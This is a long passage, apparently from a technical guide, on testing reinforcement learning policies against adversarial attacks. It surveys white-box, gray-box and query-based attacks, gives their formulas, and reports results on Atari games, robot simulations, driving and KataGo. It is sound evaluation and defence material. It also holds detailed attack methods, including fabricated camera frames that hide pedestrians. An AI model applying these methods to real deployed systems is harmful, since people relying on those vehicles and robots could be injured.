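Miller and colleagues report a detector that identified the queries of an attacker copying a classifier of handwritten digits. It scored at least 0.97, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, before the attacker had learned an accurate copy. The detector works because an attacker who knows little about a classifier tends to submit unusual inputs. It would probably flag little in the study by Chen and colleagues, where the attacker just runs the agent in its normal environment.

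Attackers can learn more about a policy over time, so an evaluator should consider the whole period it will be in use. If customers will keep a robot for ten years without an update, the test before launch should include an attacker who has had time to copy its policy. Regular retraining shortens the time a copy remains useful.

### Which levels published attacks use

The later version of the survey by Demontis and colleagues has a table that labels each published attack by knowledge level. By a hand count, about 26 of its 54 entries are white-box only, 5 combine white-box with another level, 18 are gray-box, black-box or both, and 5 are ambiguous. White-box attacks therefore appear in 57% to 67% of entries, depending on how the ambiguous ones are classified.

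The count groups gray-box attacks with black-box attacks, but Demontis and colleagues describe black-box attacks as a minority, and in the first version of their survey they put them at roughly a third. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) also write in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that most existing attacks need either white-box access or environment-specific rules, which they consider a practical limitation.

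Each entry in the table is an attack, and one paper can supply several. In the survey's first version, for example, a study by Xiao and colleagues accounts for three rows. The 5 combined entries may therefore understate how many papers test more than one knowledge level. Still, few attacks have results at two levels, so the literature offers little evidence of how much less damage an attacker does with less knowledge, and evaluators who need that comparison will usually have to run it themselves.

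Driving research has a similar gap. Of the six driving attacks in the first version of the survey, only two worked in a black-box setting. Demontis and colleagues thought this setting more realistic because most autonomous car models are not open-source. Only two considered something an attacker might be able to do in the real world, such as painting lines on a street. The study by Xiao and colleagues was the only one in both groups. An evaluator who picks attacks by their popularity in the literature would therefore test well-informed attackers and learn little about others.

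### Matching levels to the deployment

The table is a starting point for choosing levels. If several rows apply to the same system, the evaluator should run the tests for all of them.

| Deployment condition | Levels to test | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The developer has published the weights | White-box | Anyone can download the policy |
| The developer trained the deployed policy further from published weights | White-box, and gray-box with the published version | Outsiders have a close relative of the policy |
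| Customers own a device that contains the policy | White-box, and gray-box with the weights but no value function or training reward | A buyer may extract the software but not the developer's other files |
| The policy runs on the developer's servers and customers can query it | Black-box with a realistic query limit, and gray-box with a stolen copy | Customers start with queries and can learn from the answers |
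| Outsiders can watch the agent but not query it | Black-box without queries, and gray-box with a public simulator | Observation and a similar environment may be enough to train a surrogate |
| A detector or filter protects the policy | White-box including the defence, and gray-box with the policy but not the defence | The difference measures how much protection depends on secrecy |
| Staff or contractors can alter training | White-box, during training | They know the rewards and the environment |
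| Outsiders supply training data or ratings | Gray-box, during training, with what a contributor would know | They can influence learning without seeing the weights |
| The developer retrains the policy often | Gray-box with the previous version's weights, in addition to the other rows | Stolen weights are likely to be out of date |
| A successful attack could injure people, or the developer cannot replace the policy quickly | White-box, whatever the other rows require | One leak could cause harm before a new policy is ready |
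| The policy is a prototype in a closed laboratory and failure would do little harm | Black-box may be enough for now | The evaluator should choose again before release |

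## Testing a trained policy with full knowledge

In a white-box test, the evaluator can compute how the victim would respond to any observation, but must still find the observations that do the most harm. Searches that use little compute can miss most of the damage, so a good test starts with them and then moves on to stronger ones.

Most published tests give the attacker the same capability. At each step the environment is in state s, and the attacker shows the victim a perturbed observation ŝ from the set

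B(s) = {ŝ : ‖ŝ − s‖_∞ ≤ ε}

so no single number in the observation changes by more than ε. The true state stays the same. If an attacker shifts a car's position reading by a metre, the car acts on the false position but continues from where it really is.

### One-step gradient attacks

The cheapest attack needs one gradient per step. Huang and colleagues took the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an existing attack on image classifiers, and applied it to policies that play Atari games. Let x be the observation, θ the policy's weights and y its probabilities for the actions. The loss J(θ, x, y) treats the most probable action as the correct answer, so it equals minus the logarithm of that action's probability. The attacker adds

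η = ε · sign(∇_x J(θ, x, y))

The attack moves every input value by ε in whichever direction raises the loss, which makes the victim's preferred action less probable. The method relies on the victim playing well, because if the preferred action was a mistake, the attack may help the victim.

Tiny changes to a policy's input can have a large effect because they add up. The policies in these tests take four images of 84 × 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. If the output were a linear function of these numbers with weights of average size 0.01, changing each number by 0.001 in the direction that increases the output would raise it by 28,224 × 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.28.

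A policy trained with DQN needs an extra step. It always takes the action with the highest Q-value, so its output is 1 for that action and 0 for the others. A very small change to the input almost never alters this output, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and the formula gives no direction. Huang and colleagues therefore computed the attack on a softmax of the Q-values:

p(a) = exp Q(x, a) / Σ_b exp Q(x, b)

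If braking has a Q-value of 2.0 and coasting 1.8, the softmax gives them probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, which shift smoothly as the input changes. The victim still acts deterministically. An evaluator who left out the softmax would measure almost no degradation and might wrongly conclude that the policy was robust.

Huang and colleagues also tested two other limits on the perturbation. For d input values, the ℓ₂ limit caps its Euclidean length at ε√d. The ℓ₁ limit caps the total change at εd, which the attacker concentrates on the inputs with the largest gradients. With ε = 0.001 and d = 28,224, the ℓ₁ limit is about 28, enough to turn 28 input values from black to white. In one Pong example, the attacker drew a fake ball below the real one while staying within this limit. The same ε therefore allows quite different changes under different norms, so a report has to name the norm.

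The tests covered four games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders) and three training algorithms (DQN, TRPO and A3C). For each combination, Huang and colleagues trained five policies from different random starting weights, kept at most three of the best, and averaged the undiscounted return over ten runs. Every combination was vulnerable. In many cases, an ℓ_∞ attack with ε = 0.001 cut the return by half or more. For the same ε, the ℓ₁ attack did the most damage. Policies trained with DQN were more vulnerable than the others, especially to ℓ_∞ attacks on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders.

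A change of 0.001 is about a quarter of the step between neighbouring brightness levels in an 8-bit image, so rounding the image to 8 bits would erase it. An attacker could not produce such a small change with a printed sticker and would have to alter the pixel values after the camera had digitised the scene, for example by tampering with the software that feeds the policy.

A natural improvement is projected gradient descent, which takes several small gradient steps and returns to B(s) after each one. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) used ten steps with ε = 1/255 against DQN policies. The return fell from 21 to −21 on Pong, the lowest possible score, and from 34 to 0 on Freeway. They also tried 50 steps against their most robust policies, and the return fell no further. Evaluators should make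 the same check, because if the return keeps falling with more steps, the search was unfinished. A return that has levelled off shows only that more steps would not help with that objective.

### Attacks guided by the value function

Making the best action less likely is a crude objective, because the action that replaces it may be nearly as good. A value-guided attack looks for the observation that leads the victim to its worst action, as measured by the Q-function. Starting from the true observation s⁰, the attacker repeats

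s^(k+1) = Proj_B(s⁰) [ s^k − η · ∇ Q(s⁰, π(s^k)) ]

where the gradient is with respect to s^k, η is now the step size, and Proj returns the result to B(s⁰). The two different states in Q(s⁰, π(s^k)) are essential. The victim chooses its action from the false observation s^k, but the action takes effect in the true state s⁰. Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that an earlier version by Pattanaik and colleagues used Q(s^k, π(s^k)), as if the car had really moved to the false position, and that the corrected version worked better.

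The attack also depends on having a good Q-function, but PPO learns only the value function V(s). Some testers therefore search for the observation with the lowest V(ŝ). This finds an observation that looks like a bad situation, but the victim may still respond to it with a good action. On Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward, a PPO policy had a return of 4,620 without attack and 4,589 under the lowest-V attack. Random noise reduced the return slightly more, to 4,480.

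Value-guided attacks are still used when the victim has a suitable Q-function. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes one that backpropagates the Q-function's gradient through the policy to the observation. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a variant that maximises the predicted safety cost, which suits an evaluator who cares more about collisions than lost return.

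Because the victim's Q-function may be unavailable or inaccurate, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proposed two attacks that do without it. The simpler one, maximal action difference, picks the observation that changes the victim's action probabilities most:

ŝ = arg max over ŝ in B(s) of D_KL( π(·|s) ‖ π(·|ŝ) )

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ. The search can't begin at the true observation, because the divergence is at its minimum there and so its gradient is zero. Zhang and colleagues added random noise to the gradient steps.

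The justification is a theorem in the same paper. It limits the value an optimal attacker can destroy to a constant α times the largest change in action probabilities that any allowed perturbation can cause, so a policy whose actions barely change is safe. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, corrected the published α to 2·max|R| / (1 − γ)², where max|R| is the size of the largest reward. For γ = 0.99, that is 20,000 times the largest reward. Since no two policies can differ in return by more than 200 times the largest reward, the theorem gives no information once the action probabilities change by more than 0.01. The converse of the theorem does not hold, because a large change in action can do little harm. On Walker2d, the maximal action difference attack reduced the return only from 4,620 to 4,469.

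The other attack, Robust Sarsa, learns a new Q-function by watching the victim act. It minimises

Σ_i [ r_i + γQ(s′_i, a′_i) − Q(s_i, a_i) ]² + λ Σ_i max over â near a_i of [ Q(s_i, â) − Q(s_i, a_i) ]²

The first sum makes Q consistent with the rewards that the victim collects. The second penalises large changes in Q when the action changes slightly, since these would send the gradient in useless directions. The attacker then uses this Q in the value-guided attack. Robust Sarsa cut the Walker2d return by 80%, to 914, although attacks that need less computation had hardly affected the same policy.

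### Why step-by-step attacks are short-sighted

In all these attacks, the attacker chooses each perturbation separately. Even with a perfect Q-function, a value-guided attacker chooses each perturbation as if it were the last, because Q^π measures the victim's expected return when nobody disturbs it after the current action.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. A delivery car starts at a junction J. Going straight takes it to its destination. Turning left leads to a slow side road S, and turning right leads to a narrow bridge B, where any action except "right" puts the car in the river. The victim goes straight when it sees J, left when it sees S and right when it sees B. The attacker can show it any of these three observations at any step. The discount factor γ is 0.9. The table gives the reward and what happens next.

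| True state | Victim sees J, goes straight | Victim sees S, goes left | Victim sees B, goes right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junction J | 10, end | −1, on to S | 0, on to B |
| Side road S | 4, end | 4, end | 4, end |
| Bridge B | −20, end | −20, end | 8, end |

Without an attack, the car goes straight and its return is 10. A value-guided attacker compares the Q-values at the junction:

- Q^π(J, straight) = 10
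- Q^π(J, left) = −1 + 0.9 × 4 = 2.6
- Q^π(J, right) = 0 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.2

The lowest is "left", so the attacker shows the victim S. Nothing can go wrong on the side road, and the return is 2.6, a degradation of 7.4. An attacker who only minimised the next reward would make the same choice.

An attacker who plans ahead shows the victim B at the junction, so it turns right onto the bridge, and then shows it J, so it drives straight into the river. The return is 0 + 0.9 × (−20) = −18, a degradation of 28. Both attackers had the same capability and the same accurate Q-function. The value-guided attacker would also have crashed the car on the bridge, where "straight" has the lowest Q-value, but it never sent the car there because the Q^π value of turning right is calculated as if the car will then cross safely.

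Sun, Zheng and colleagues sorted the existing step-by-step attacks into four types and proved that each can miss the strongest attack.

### The attacker's own decision problem

Planning ahead is exactly what reinforcement learning does, and an attacker can use it. Once the victim's policy is fixed, the victim is just another part of the environment. Zhang and colleagues (2020) showed that the attacker then faces an ordinary decision process with the same states. Its actions are the observations it can show, and its transition probabilities are

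p̂(s′ | s, ŝ) = Σ_a π(a | ŝ) · p(s′ | s, a)

The victim chooses a from the false observation ŝ, and the environment responds from the true state s. The attacker's reward is minus the victim's expected reward on that transition:

R̂(s, ŝ, s′) = − [ Σ_a π(a | ŝ) · p(s′ | s, a) · R(s, a, s′) ] / p̂(s′ | s, ŝ)

Showing an observation outside B(s) earns a large penalty, so the best attacker never does it. Every policy for this process is an attack on the victim, and the optimal policy is the optimal adversary. Written in terms of the victim's return, the values under that adversary satisfy

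Ṽ(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σ_a π(a | ŝ) Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) · [ R(s, a, s′) + γṼ(s′) ]

The value Ṽ(s′) on the right assumes that the attack continues, while Q^π does not. Because γ is below 1, an attacker who starts from any values and applies the right-hand side repeatedly will approach the correct ones.

In the delivery example, the computation starts with Ṽ = 0 everywhere. The first round gives Ṽ(S) = 4 and Ṽ(B) = −20. The junction's value is the lowest of 10, −1 and 0, which is the −1 for turning left. The attacker who looks only at the next reward makes the same choice. The second round uses the new values for S and B, so the junction's value becomes the lowest of 10, −1 + 0.9 × 4 = 2.6 and 0 + 0.9 × (−20) = −18. The attacker switches to turning right, and further rounds change nothing.

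The derivation requires a fixed victim that acts only on its current observation. If the victim's actions also depend on a memory of earlier observations, the attacker's state has to include that memory. The best attack on a victim without memory needs no memory or randomness if the attacker sees the full state.

A policy can have this kind of weakness even without a neural network. Zhang and colleagues (2021) computed the optimal policy for a small grid exactly. The agent earned +1 for reaching a target and −1 for each encounter with a trap. An attacker who could shift the agent's observed position by only one cell made it run into a trap repeatedly without ever reaching the target.

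### Learning the adversary

Solving the equation exactly requires the transition probabilities and a short list of states. For larger problems, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network as the adversary. The procedure is:

1. Observe the true state s_t and draw a perturbation Δ from the adversary's network.
2. Add Δ to s_t and clip the result to B(s_t), which gives ŝ_t.
3. Let the victim act on ŝ_t, and observe its reward r_t and the next state.
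4. Store s_t, Δ, −r_t and s_{t+1}.
5. After a batch of steps, update the adversary with a standard algorithm such as PPO, then collect a new batch.

None of these steps uses the victim's weights, but a white-box attacker can use the method too, so it belongs in a white-box test.

Zhang and colleagues put "optimal" in quotation marks when they describe the trained adversary. The optimal solution of the decision process is the strongest attack, but training may not find it. The result depends on the training settings, so the team tried various settings for this attack and for Robust Sarsa and reported the lowest return. In their comparison of defences, they trained hundreds of separate adversaries against each victim. Training one adversary with default settings is a much weaker test.

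An attacker can also use the victim's weights to train a network that generates perturbations. Xiao, Peng and colleagues (2019) did this in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using gradient descent through the victim's own networks to lower the expected return. Their network outputs perturbations of the form ε·tanh(·), which can never exceed the budget, and needs only one pass per step once trained. They classed this attack and the one-step gradient attack as fast enough to run in real time, and a method that optimises each perturbation separately as too slow.

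### The director and the actor

The learned adversary has trouble with images. It has to choose a change for every input value, which means 28,224 numbers at each step for the Atari policies above. Those games have at most 18 actions, so most of the adversary's choices don't affect what the victim does.

Sun, Zheng and colleagues developed an attack called PA-AD (Policy Adversarial Actor Director), which splits the task between two programs. The *director* learns through reinforcement learning how to mislead the victim, for example by making it turn right at the junction. The *actor* then uses the victim's weights to compute an observation that has this effect.

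For a deterministic victim, the director names a target action â, and the actor looks for the ŝ in B(s) that maximises

π(â | ŝ) − max over a ≠ â of π(a | ŝ)

This puts the target action as far ahead of the closest alternative as possible. For a victim that chooses randomly among its actions, the director chooses a direction for shifting the action probabilities, such as less braking and more coasting, and the actor shifts them as far in that direction as the budget allows. For continuous actions, such as steering angles, the actor brings the victim's action as close as possible to the target. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) describes the actor's step as a targeted version of FGSM.

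Like the learned adversary, the director receives −r_t after each step, so it can plan ahead. It can discover that the bridge is worth reaching without having to learn which pixels make the victim turn right.

Sun, Zheng and colleagues proved that the restricted search still includes an optimal attack. At least one of the most damaging changes an attacker could make to the victim's policy within the budget pushes the action probabilities as far as possible in some direction. An optimal director with a perfect actor is therefore an optimal adversary. In practice, the director's training may end before it becomes optimal, and the actor solves its problem only approximately.

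### Results on Atari

Sun, Zheng and colleagues compared the attacks on policies trained with DQN and A2C. The learned adversary and the director had the same number of training steps. The table gives the average return over 1,000 episodes, so lower numbers mean stronger attacks. The budgets are for pixel values between 0 and 1.

| Attack | Pong, DQN (ε = 0.0002) | RoadRunner, DQN (ε = 0.0005) | Pong, A2C (ε = 0.0005) | RoadRunner, A2C (ε = 0.002) |
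|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 46,278 | 20 | 34,367 |
| Random noise | 21 | 44,725 | 20 | 35,851 |
| FGSM on the best action | −10 | 17,012 | −4 | 9,198 |
| Same objective, with momentum | −14 | 15,823 | −11 | 5,410 |
| Value-guided | 14 | 5,765 | No Q-function | No Q-function |
| Maximal action difference | 15 | 36,074 | 18 | 31,856 |
| Learned adversary | 20 | 43,615 | 20 | 36,550 |
| Director and actor | −21 | 0 | −13 | 2,773 |

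The director and actor produced the lowest return in all four columns, and against DQN they reached the lowest possible score in both games. The ranking of the attacks that need less compute depended on the game. Against DQN, the value-guided attack beat FGSM on RoadRunner but was much weaker than FGSM on Pong.

The learned adversary did about as little harm as random noise. On Pong with DQN it caused a degradation of 1, while the director and actor caused 42 with the same budget. An exact solution to its decision problem would have been at least as strong as any other attack in the table, so it failed because it was hard to train on images. An evaluator who relied on it for its theoretical guarantee would have judged the policy almost invulnerable, even though an attacker could defeat it completely.

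### Results on Hopper and Walker

Observations in the robot simulations are much smaller, with 11 numbers for Hopper, a one-legged robot, and 17 for Walker, so training an adversary is far easier. The table gives the average returns of PPO policies in two sets of tests. The 2021 columns come from Sun, Zheng and colleagues, and the 2025 columns come from *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025).

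| Attack | Hopper, 2021 | Hopper, 2025 | Walker, 2021 | Walker, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,167 | 3,081 | 4,472 | 4,622 |
| Random noise | 2,101 | 2,923 | 3,007 | 4,628 |
| Maximal action difference | 1,410 | 1,763 | 2,869 | 4,507 |
| Robust Sarsa | 794 | 756 | 1,336 | 1,062 |
| Learned adversary | 636 | 79 | 1,086 | 719 |
| Director and actor | 160 | 823 | 804 | 336 |

Attacks that account for later rewards did far more damage than noise or maximal action difference. The order of the two strongest attacks varied. In the 2025 Hopper test, the learned adversary, which doesn't use the policy's weights, reduced the return to 79, while the director and actor, which do, reduced it to 823. An evaluator who ran only the attack that uses the most knowledge would have reported a drop in return of 2,258 instead of 3,002.

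The choice of attack matters even more when a policy has been trained with a defence. SA-PPO, a training method by Zhang and colleagues (2020), penalises a policy if small changes in its observations cause large changes in its actions. A Walker policy trained this way had a return of 4,487 without attack. Robust Sarsa reduced the return to 3,808 and the learned adversary reduced it to 2,908, so in 2021 the defence seemed to preserve about two-thirds of it. The later director and actor attack reduced the return to 1,042.

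The newest attack isn't always the strongest against a defended policy either. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* proposes a defence called CAR-PPO. One Hopper policy trained with it had a return of 3,566 without attack, 3,232 against the director and actor, and 2,977 against the learned adversary. Robust Sarsa, the oldest of the three attacks, reduced the return to 1,990.

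Training against a particular attack can also distort the comparison. Sun, Zheng and colleagues trained a Hopper policy against their own director and actor attack. That attack later reduced the policy's return only from 3,449 to 2,521, while the learned adversary reduced it to 1,529. The policy had probably become better at resisting the attack it trained against than attacks in general. A test of a defended policy should therefore include strong attacks that were not used in its training. Andam and colleagues, for example, test their defences against a large and varied set of adaptive attackers.

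### Attacks from 2025 and 2026

*Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* introduces AAT, an attack that uses a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to choose each perturbation based on earlier ones. It processes several windows of recent history, by default 5, 10 and 20 steps long, to capture both short-term and longer-term patterns.

To train AAT in the white-box setting, its developers first collected 40,000 episodes in which simpler attacks or random noise disturbed the victim. From these they estimated the advantage A of each perturbation, meaning how much better it served the attacker than the average in that situation. They then shrank extreme estimates with the formula

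Ã = A / (1 + λ|A|)

which keeps every value between −1/λ and 1/λ, so one wild overestimate can't dominate the training. During an attack, one network predicts the highest advantage available in the current state, and the transformer generates a perturbation to match it. The result depends heavily on the data. In Seaquest, AAT trained only on weak attacks left a DQN policy with a return of 2,326, compared with 2,385 without attack.

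AAT lowered returns the most on Breakout. Policies trained with four different algorithms had returns of 356 to 427 without attack, 34 to 41 under FGSM, 46 to 66 under the director and actor, and 6 to 8 under AAT. On undefended Pong policies, AAT had little room to improve, because FGSM already brought every return to −19.6 or below and the minimum is −21. The differences were clearer on a DQN policy with adversarial training, which means it was trained against attacks. Its return was 17.9 without attack, 16.1 under FGSM, −4.7 under the director and actor, and −10.2 under AAT. Overall, the paper reports that AAT had an advantage of about 3% over earlier reward-based attacks.

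These numbers aren't directly comparable with those of Sun, Zheng and colleagues. AAT's budget on Atari is an ℓ₂ length of 1.5. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about 45 times the largest ℓ₂ length allowed by the budget of 0.0002 in the Pong test above. The larger budget may explain why FGSM did so well.

The paper attributes AAT's success to its use of history, but the derivation of the optimal adversary shows that an attacker without memory can already be optimal if the victim has no memory and the attacker sees the full state. History may help because a few frames don't reveal the full state, or because it makes a good attack easier to learn. In either case, AAT's results suggest that earlier searches had not found the worst-case attack.

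AAT was also faster than FGSM in Pong, taking 1.6 milliseconds to produce a perturbation compared with 5.3. A controller that acts 20 times a second has 50 milliseconds between decisions, so both attacks could keep up on similar hardware.

Other recent work changes the attacker's capability. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that defences for image-based policies look strong mainly because attacks limited by ε barely change what an image shows. In their driving example, a gradient attack with a fairly large budget of 15/255 adds visible noise to a camera frame but leaves the pedestrians where they are.

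Their attack, SHIFT, replaces the frame with a realistic false one. The attacker knows the policy and every defence, sees the true state in real time, and can use a copy of the environment. The attacker first trains a diffusion model, a network that generates images by gradually removing noise, to produce frames that fit the recent history. During the attack, the model is steered towards frames that make the victim choose actions with low Q-values, while a second network helps keep the frames realistic. One version removes the pedestrians from a crossing. Another shows a consistent but imaginary journey in which the car has already passed the crossing.

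SHIFT cut returns by more than half in various environments and defeated the defences it was tested against, including some that use diffusion models to clean up perturbed images. Attacks without an ε limit had appeared before. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) cites work by Korkmaz that found weaknesses even in robustly trained policies. Those attacks used simple changes such as rotating the image. Sun, Liu and colleagues found that people could notice these changes or diffusion-based defences could undo them.

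SHIFT is guided by Q^π, which assumes that the victim will act undisturbed afterwards, so a version that planned ahead might do more damage. Its results belong in a separate column from those for attacks limited by ε. An evaluator worried about someone replacing the whole camera feed needs a separate test, with a limit such as "any frame that the car's detector accepts" in place of ε.

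## Testing with partial knowledge

A gray-box test withholds some of the information a white-box attacker has and measures how much damage the attacker can still do. Without the victim's weights, an attacker usually trains a surrogate model, builds the attack on it, and relies on transfer, the tendency of an attack built on one model to work on another. An attacker who can query the victim or has slightly outdated information has other options.

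### From the knowledge record to a result

The procedure is:

1. Decide from the knowledge record what to withhold, and remove it from the attack code too. It is easy to leave in a detail such as how the victim scales its inputs.
2. Train surrogates from what remains. An attacker with the environment can train its own agent on the same task, while one who can only watch has to imitate the victim.
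3. Build the attack on a surrogate with the methods of a white-box test.
4. Run the attack on the victim, with the same capability and budget as in the white-box test.
5. Compare the result with the strongest full-access attack on the same victim and with random noise of the same size.

A convenient summary is the share of the full-access damage that survives:

T = (R₀ − R_s) / (R₀ − R_w)

R₀ is the victim's return without attack, R_s its return under the surrogate attack, and R_w its return under the full-access attack. Suppose a driving policy scores 200 without attack, 140 under the surrogate attack and 50 under the full-access attack. Then T = (200 − 140)/(200 − 50) = 0.4. A value above 1 means the full-access attack was not the strongest one available to a white-box attacker, who could have trained the same surrogate.

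The evaluator should vary the surrogate's training algorithm, architecture and random seed, as well as the share of the observations that the attacker sees. The seed matters more than it would for a classifier because, as Huang and colleagues point out, the random starting weights influence which states an agent meets during training. Two policies trained for the same task may therefore come to rely on different features.

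Testing every combination of three algorithms, two architectures, five seeds and three shares would take 90 surrogates. An evaluator can use fewer surrogates by starting with the one most like the victim, changing one property at a time, and then testing the exact combination in the knowledge record. Both the average return over the surrogates and the lowest are worth reporting, because the average describes an attacker who has to choose one surrogate and gets one attempt, while the lowest describes an attacker who can keep trying.

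### Transfer between separately trained policies

Huang and colleagues measured transfer in two settings on their Atari policies. The attacker trains the surrogate with the victim's algorithm in transfer across policies, and with a different algorithm in transfer across algorithms. They tested every pairing of the best-performing policies for each game.

The attack did less damage as the attacker knew less. Full access was the most harmful, followed by transfer across policies and then transfer across algorithms. Transfer across algorithms still cut the return significantly in most games, especially with larger budgets. Under the ℓ₁ limit, which lets the attacker change a few pixels a lot, it was nearly as effective as full access for most combinations of game and algorithm. This may be because any competent Pong policy will react to a fake ball. All the surrogate policies performed well,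 so the results don't cover an attacker who fails to train a good one.

*How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, a 2025 study of robot policies that learn by copying demonstrations, similarly found that transfer within one algorithm was generally the strongest, and that transfer across algorithms was weaker but usually beat random perturbations. It labels the first "grey-box" and the second "black-box", whereas Huang and colleagues call both black-box.

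An average over pairings can hide large differences between them. Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers*, studied simulated robots whose attacker slightly displaces the robot itself, like a bump in the ground, instead of falsifying its observation. They searched for displaced states from which a policy would go on to violate a safety rule, such as staying upright. They then checked how many of the states that were dangerous for one policy were also dangerous for another. If U_A is the set found for policy A and U_B contains all the states that are dangerous for policy B, the transfer ratio is

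T(A→B) = |U_A ∩ U_B| / |U_A|

For the one-legged Hopper robot, 98% of the dangerous states found for a PPO policy also caused an A2C policy to fail, but only 13% of those found for the A2C policy caused the PPO policy to fail. Of the dangerous states found for a TRPO policy, 97% caused the A2C policy to fail, but only 23% caused the PPO policy to fail.

A difference in the number of dangerous states is at best part of the explanation for the asymmetry. If both searches had found every dangerous state, the two ratios for PPO and A2C would have the same numerator, and A2C would have about 0.98/0.13 ≈ 7.5 times as many dangerous states. The A2C policy did seem more fragile under random displacements, which caused a violation in 1.29% of trials, compared with 0.41% for PPO. But the directed search succeeded less often against A2C (2.18% of trials) than against PPO (5.27%).

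Transfer also depended on the robot, and was lower overall for HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, than for Hopper or the four-legged Ant. On Ant, the states found for a policy trained with DDPG made every other policy fail at least 78% of the time. An evaluator who used a single surrogate could therefore get very different results depending on which one they chose. For example, one who used an A2C surrogate to attack the PPO policy on Hopper would miss most of its weaknesses.

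### Attackers who can only eavesdrop

Training a surrogate agent requires access to the environment, which an attacker may not have. *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Inkawhich, Chen and Li, 2019) considers an attacker who can alter the frames that reach the victim but otherwise only listens to the traffic between the victim and its environment. Its example is a vehicle that sends its camera feed over a wireless network to a server, which sends back commands on a separate channel. If the vehicle encrypts only some channels, an attacker may overhear the states but not the actions or rewards.

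The attacker trains a proxy, a network that learns a task related to the victim's. The idea is that related tasks require similar features, so a perturbation that disrupts those features in the proxy should also disrupt them in the victim. The table compares the proxies with a surrogate agent trained in the victim's environment.

| What the attacker overhears | Proxy | What the proxy learns to predict | Strength of the attack |
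|---|---|---|---|
| States | "Psychic" | The next frame | Generally the weakest, but about equal to the surrogate agent on Breakout |
| States and rewards | "Assessor" | The victim's return from the current state | Usually needs a larger ε to match the surrogate agent |
| States and actions | "Imitator" | The victim's next action | Comparable to the surrogate agent in all four games |
| States, actions and rewards | Any of these, plus a predictor that takes the action into account | Which moments matter most | Better than random timing, worse than timing with the surrogate agent |

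The psychic works because the movement of the victim's paddle from one frame to the next reveals the action it took. In Breakout, little else moves unpredictably. In Seaquest, the psychic also has to predict the movement of fish that the victim doesn't control, so it learns a noisier approximation of the victim's policy.

An attacker with all three signals can limit perturbations to the moments when they do the most harm. One network predicts the next frame for each possible action, and the assessor estimates the value of each predicted frame. The attacker perturbs the current frame only if those values differ widely, for example when the ball is close to the paddle in Pong.

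The victims were DQN and PPO agents for Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders and Seaquest. Inkawhich and colleagues found that small random noise alone considerably reduced the scores of ordinary agents. They therefore trained their victims with noise, so that a drop in score would show that the attack had transferred from the surrogate, and not that the agents were fragile to any disturbance.

To train the proxies, Inkawhich and colleagues filled a buffer with 100,000 observations, trained on it for 30 passes, refilled it, and continued for 2.5 million training steps. At 64 observations per step, this required about 5 million distinct observations, or four days of eavesdropping on an agent that acts 15 times a second. A knowledge record should include this number, as it would a query limit.

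Inkawhich and colleagues call the surrogate agent an upper-bound baseline, but that agent never had the victim's weights. Their results show that an imitator can replace access to the environment. They don't show how much damage an attacker with full access to the victim would have done.

In the same study, an attack that took several gradient steps with momentum did no better after transfer than a single-step attack, probably because the extra steps fitted the perturbation too closely to the surrogate. Evaluators should therefore include one-step attacks when testing with surrogates, even if those attacks are clearly weaker in the white-box test.

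### Queries without weights

An attacker who can query the victim doesn't need a surrogate. The best-known example is *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022), which attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. The attacker plays against KataGo and, like any player, can only place stones or pass. It can also run KataGo's network on any board position, but it can't read the weights or compute gradients. The researchers imposed the limit on weights and gradients themselves, since anyone could download KataGo.

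The attacker is an adversary that trains by playing many games against a frozen copy of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. It chooses each move by searching through possible continuations, and it queries KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Training starts against early versions of KataGo and moves to stronger ones as the adversary improves. The attacker can use the early versions because KataGo's developers publish its whole training history. A knowledge record for this attack should include these versions, since an attacker who could query only the finished program would not have these easier opponents to train against.

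KataGo itself can also search before it moves. Its strength depends on how many positions it examines, called visits. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) put the threshold for superhuman play at 64 visits for one of the versions they attacked.

Wang and colleagues first found an adversary that tricks KataGo into passing too early, which ends the game while the adversary is ahead. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. A rule against passing while the outcome is still open completely defeated this adversary. The researchers then trained a new adversary against the protected version and found a second weakness. This "cyclic" adversary, trained with 14% of KataGo's compute, lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. Both adversaries lose to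 human amateurs, so they win by exploiting KataGo's mistakes rather than by playing well.

KataGo's developers later added positions from the cyclic attack to its training. Tseng and colleagues tested the resulting versions and two defences of their own. One alternated nine times between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. The other replaced the network's architecture with a vision transformer, in case the old architecture caused the vulnerability. The table shows KataGo's results with these defences.

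| Version under attack | Adversary | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, with the passing rule | Passing | No search | 0% |
| 2022, with the passing rule | Cyclic | No search | 100% |
| 2022, with the passing rule | Cyclic | 4,096 | 95.7% |
| 2022, without the rule | Cyclic | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023, trained on cyclic positions | The same cyclic adversary | 32 | 0% |
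| May 2023, trained on cyclic positions | Cyclic, after more training | 4,096 | 47% |
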